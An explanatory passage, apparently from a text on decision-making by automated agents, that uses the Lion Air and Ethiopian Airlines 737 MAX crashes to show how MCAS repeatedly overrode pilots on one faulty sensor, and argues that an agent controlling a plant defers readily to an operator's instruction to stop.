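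An instruction to stop needs less scrutiny. If an operator with the authority to stop the plant says "Shut it down", the agent should do so even if it thinks a leak is very unlikely. At worst, obeying causes one unnecessary stoppage, and the operator may have seen something they have no time to explain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show the danger of automation that relies on one sensor and works against the pilots. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

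On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the left angle-of-attack sensor had an error of 21°. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, relied on that sensor and pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch to trim it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in under seven minutes.

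According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the commands kept recurring because MCAS reset when a pilot released the trim switch, then issued another command if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later. The captain's inputs were good evidence that the nose-down commands were wrong, but the software used them only as a signal to start again. It also acted repeatedly on one false reading, much as a careless agent might multiply the odds each time an operator repeats a claim. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, and KNKT found that two full commands without correction could take it to its nose-down limit.

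The crew had little help in finding the fault. MCAS wasn't in their manuals, and the alert meant to warn them of a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on aircraft without an optional display. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the figure on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmissions, so it wasn't an independent check.

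A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on the previous flight. After 12 MCAS activations, they switched off the stabiliser's electric trim and regained control. Their report after landing listed some malfunctions but did not mention the continuous stall warning or that they had switched off the trim. If an engineer had asked what they had to do to keep the aircraft under control, the next crew might have had a better warning.

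The second crash happened on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX dived into the ground six minutes after take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators again attributed the loss of control to a false angle-of-attack reading from a single source.

These crashes don't prove that a person should always overrule a sensor. KNKT also criticised the Lion Air crew's coordination, and the first officer, who took over the controls near the end, trimmed too little to counter MCAS. But Boeing's design relied on pilots to correct the automation and made that very hard, while its safety analysis assumed they would respond correctly within three seconds.

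The redesign changed both the sensor data MCAS relies on and how much it can do. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the software must use both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. The Lion Air sensors differed by nearly four times that much. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors show a high angle, and it must leave the pilots able to raise or lower the nose with the control column alone. Boeing also made the disagreement alert standard, and pilots now receive special training.

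With only two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong, but it doesn't need to. The FAA accepts the loss of MCAS after a fault because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. In the compressor room, doing nothing isn't guaranteed to be safe. If the agent did nothing whenever the operator contradicted the detector, the plant would keep running. With the tenfold loss for a leak, the expected loss would be 7.3, compared with 1 for stopping. Before the agent could safely do nothing in a disagreement, the plant would have to give it a safe fallback, such as a short pause that the operator can end once somebody has checked the room.
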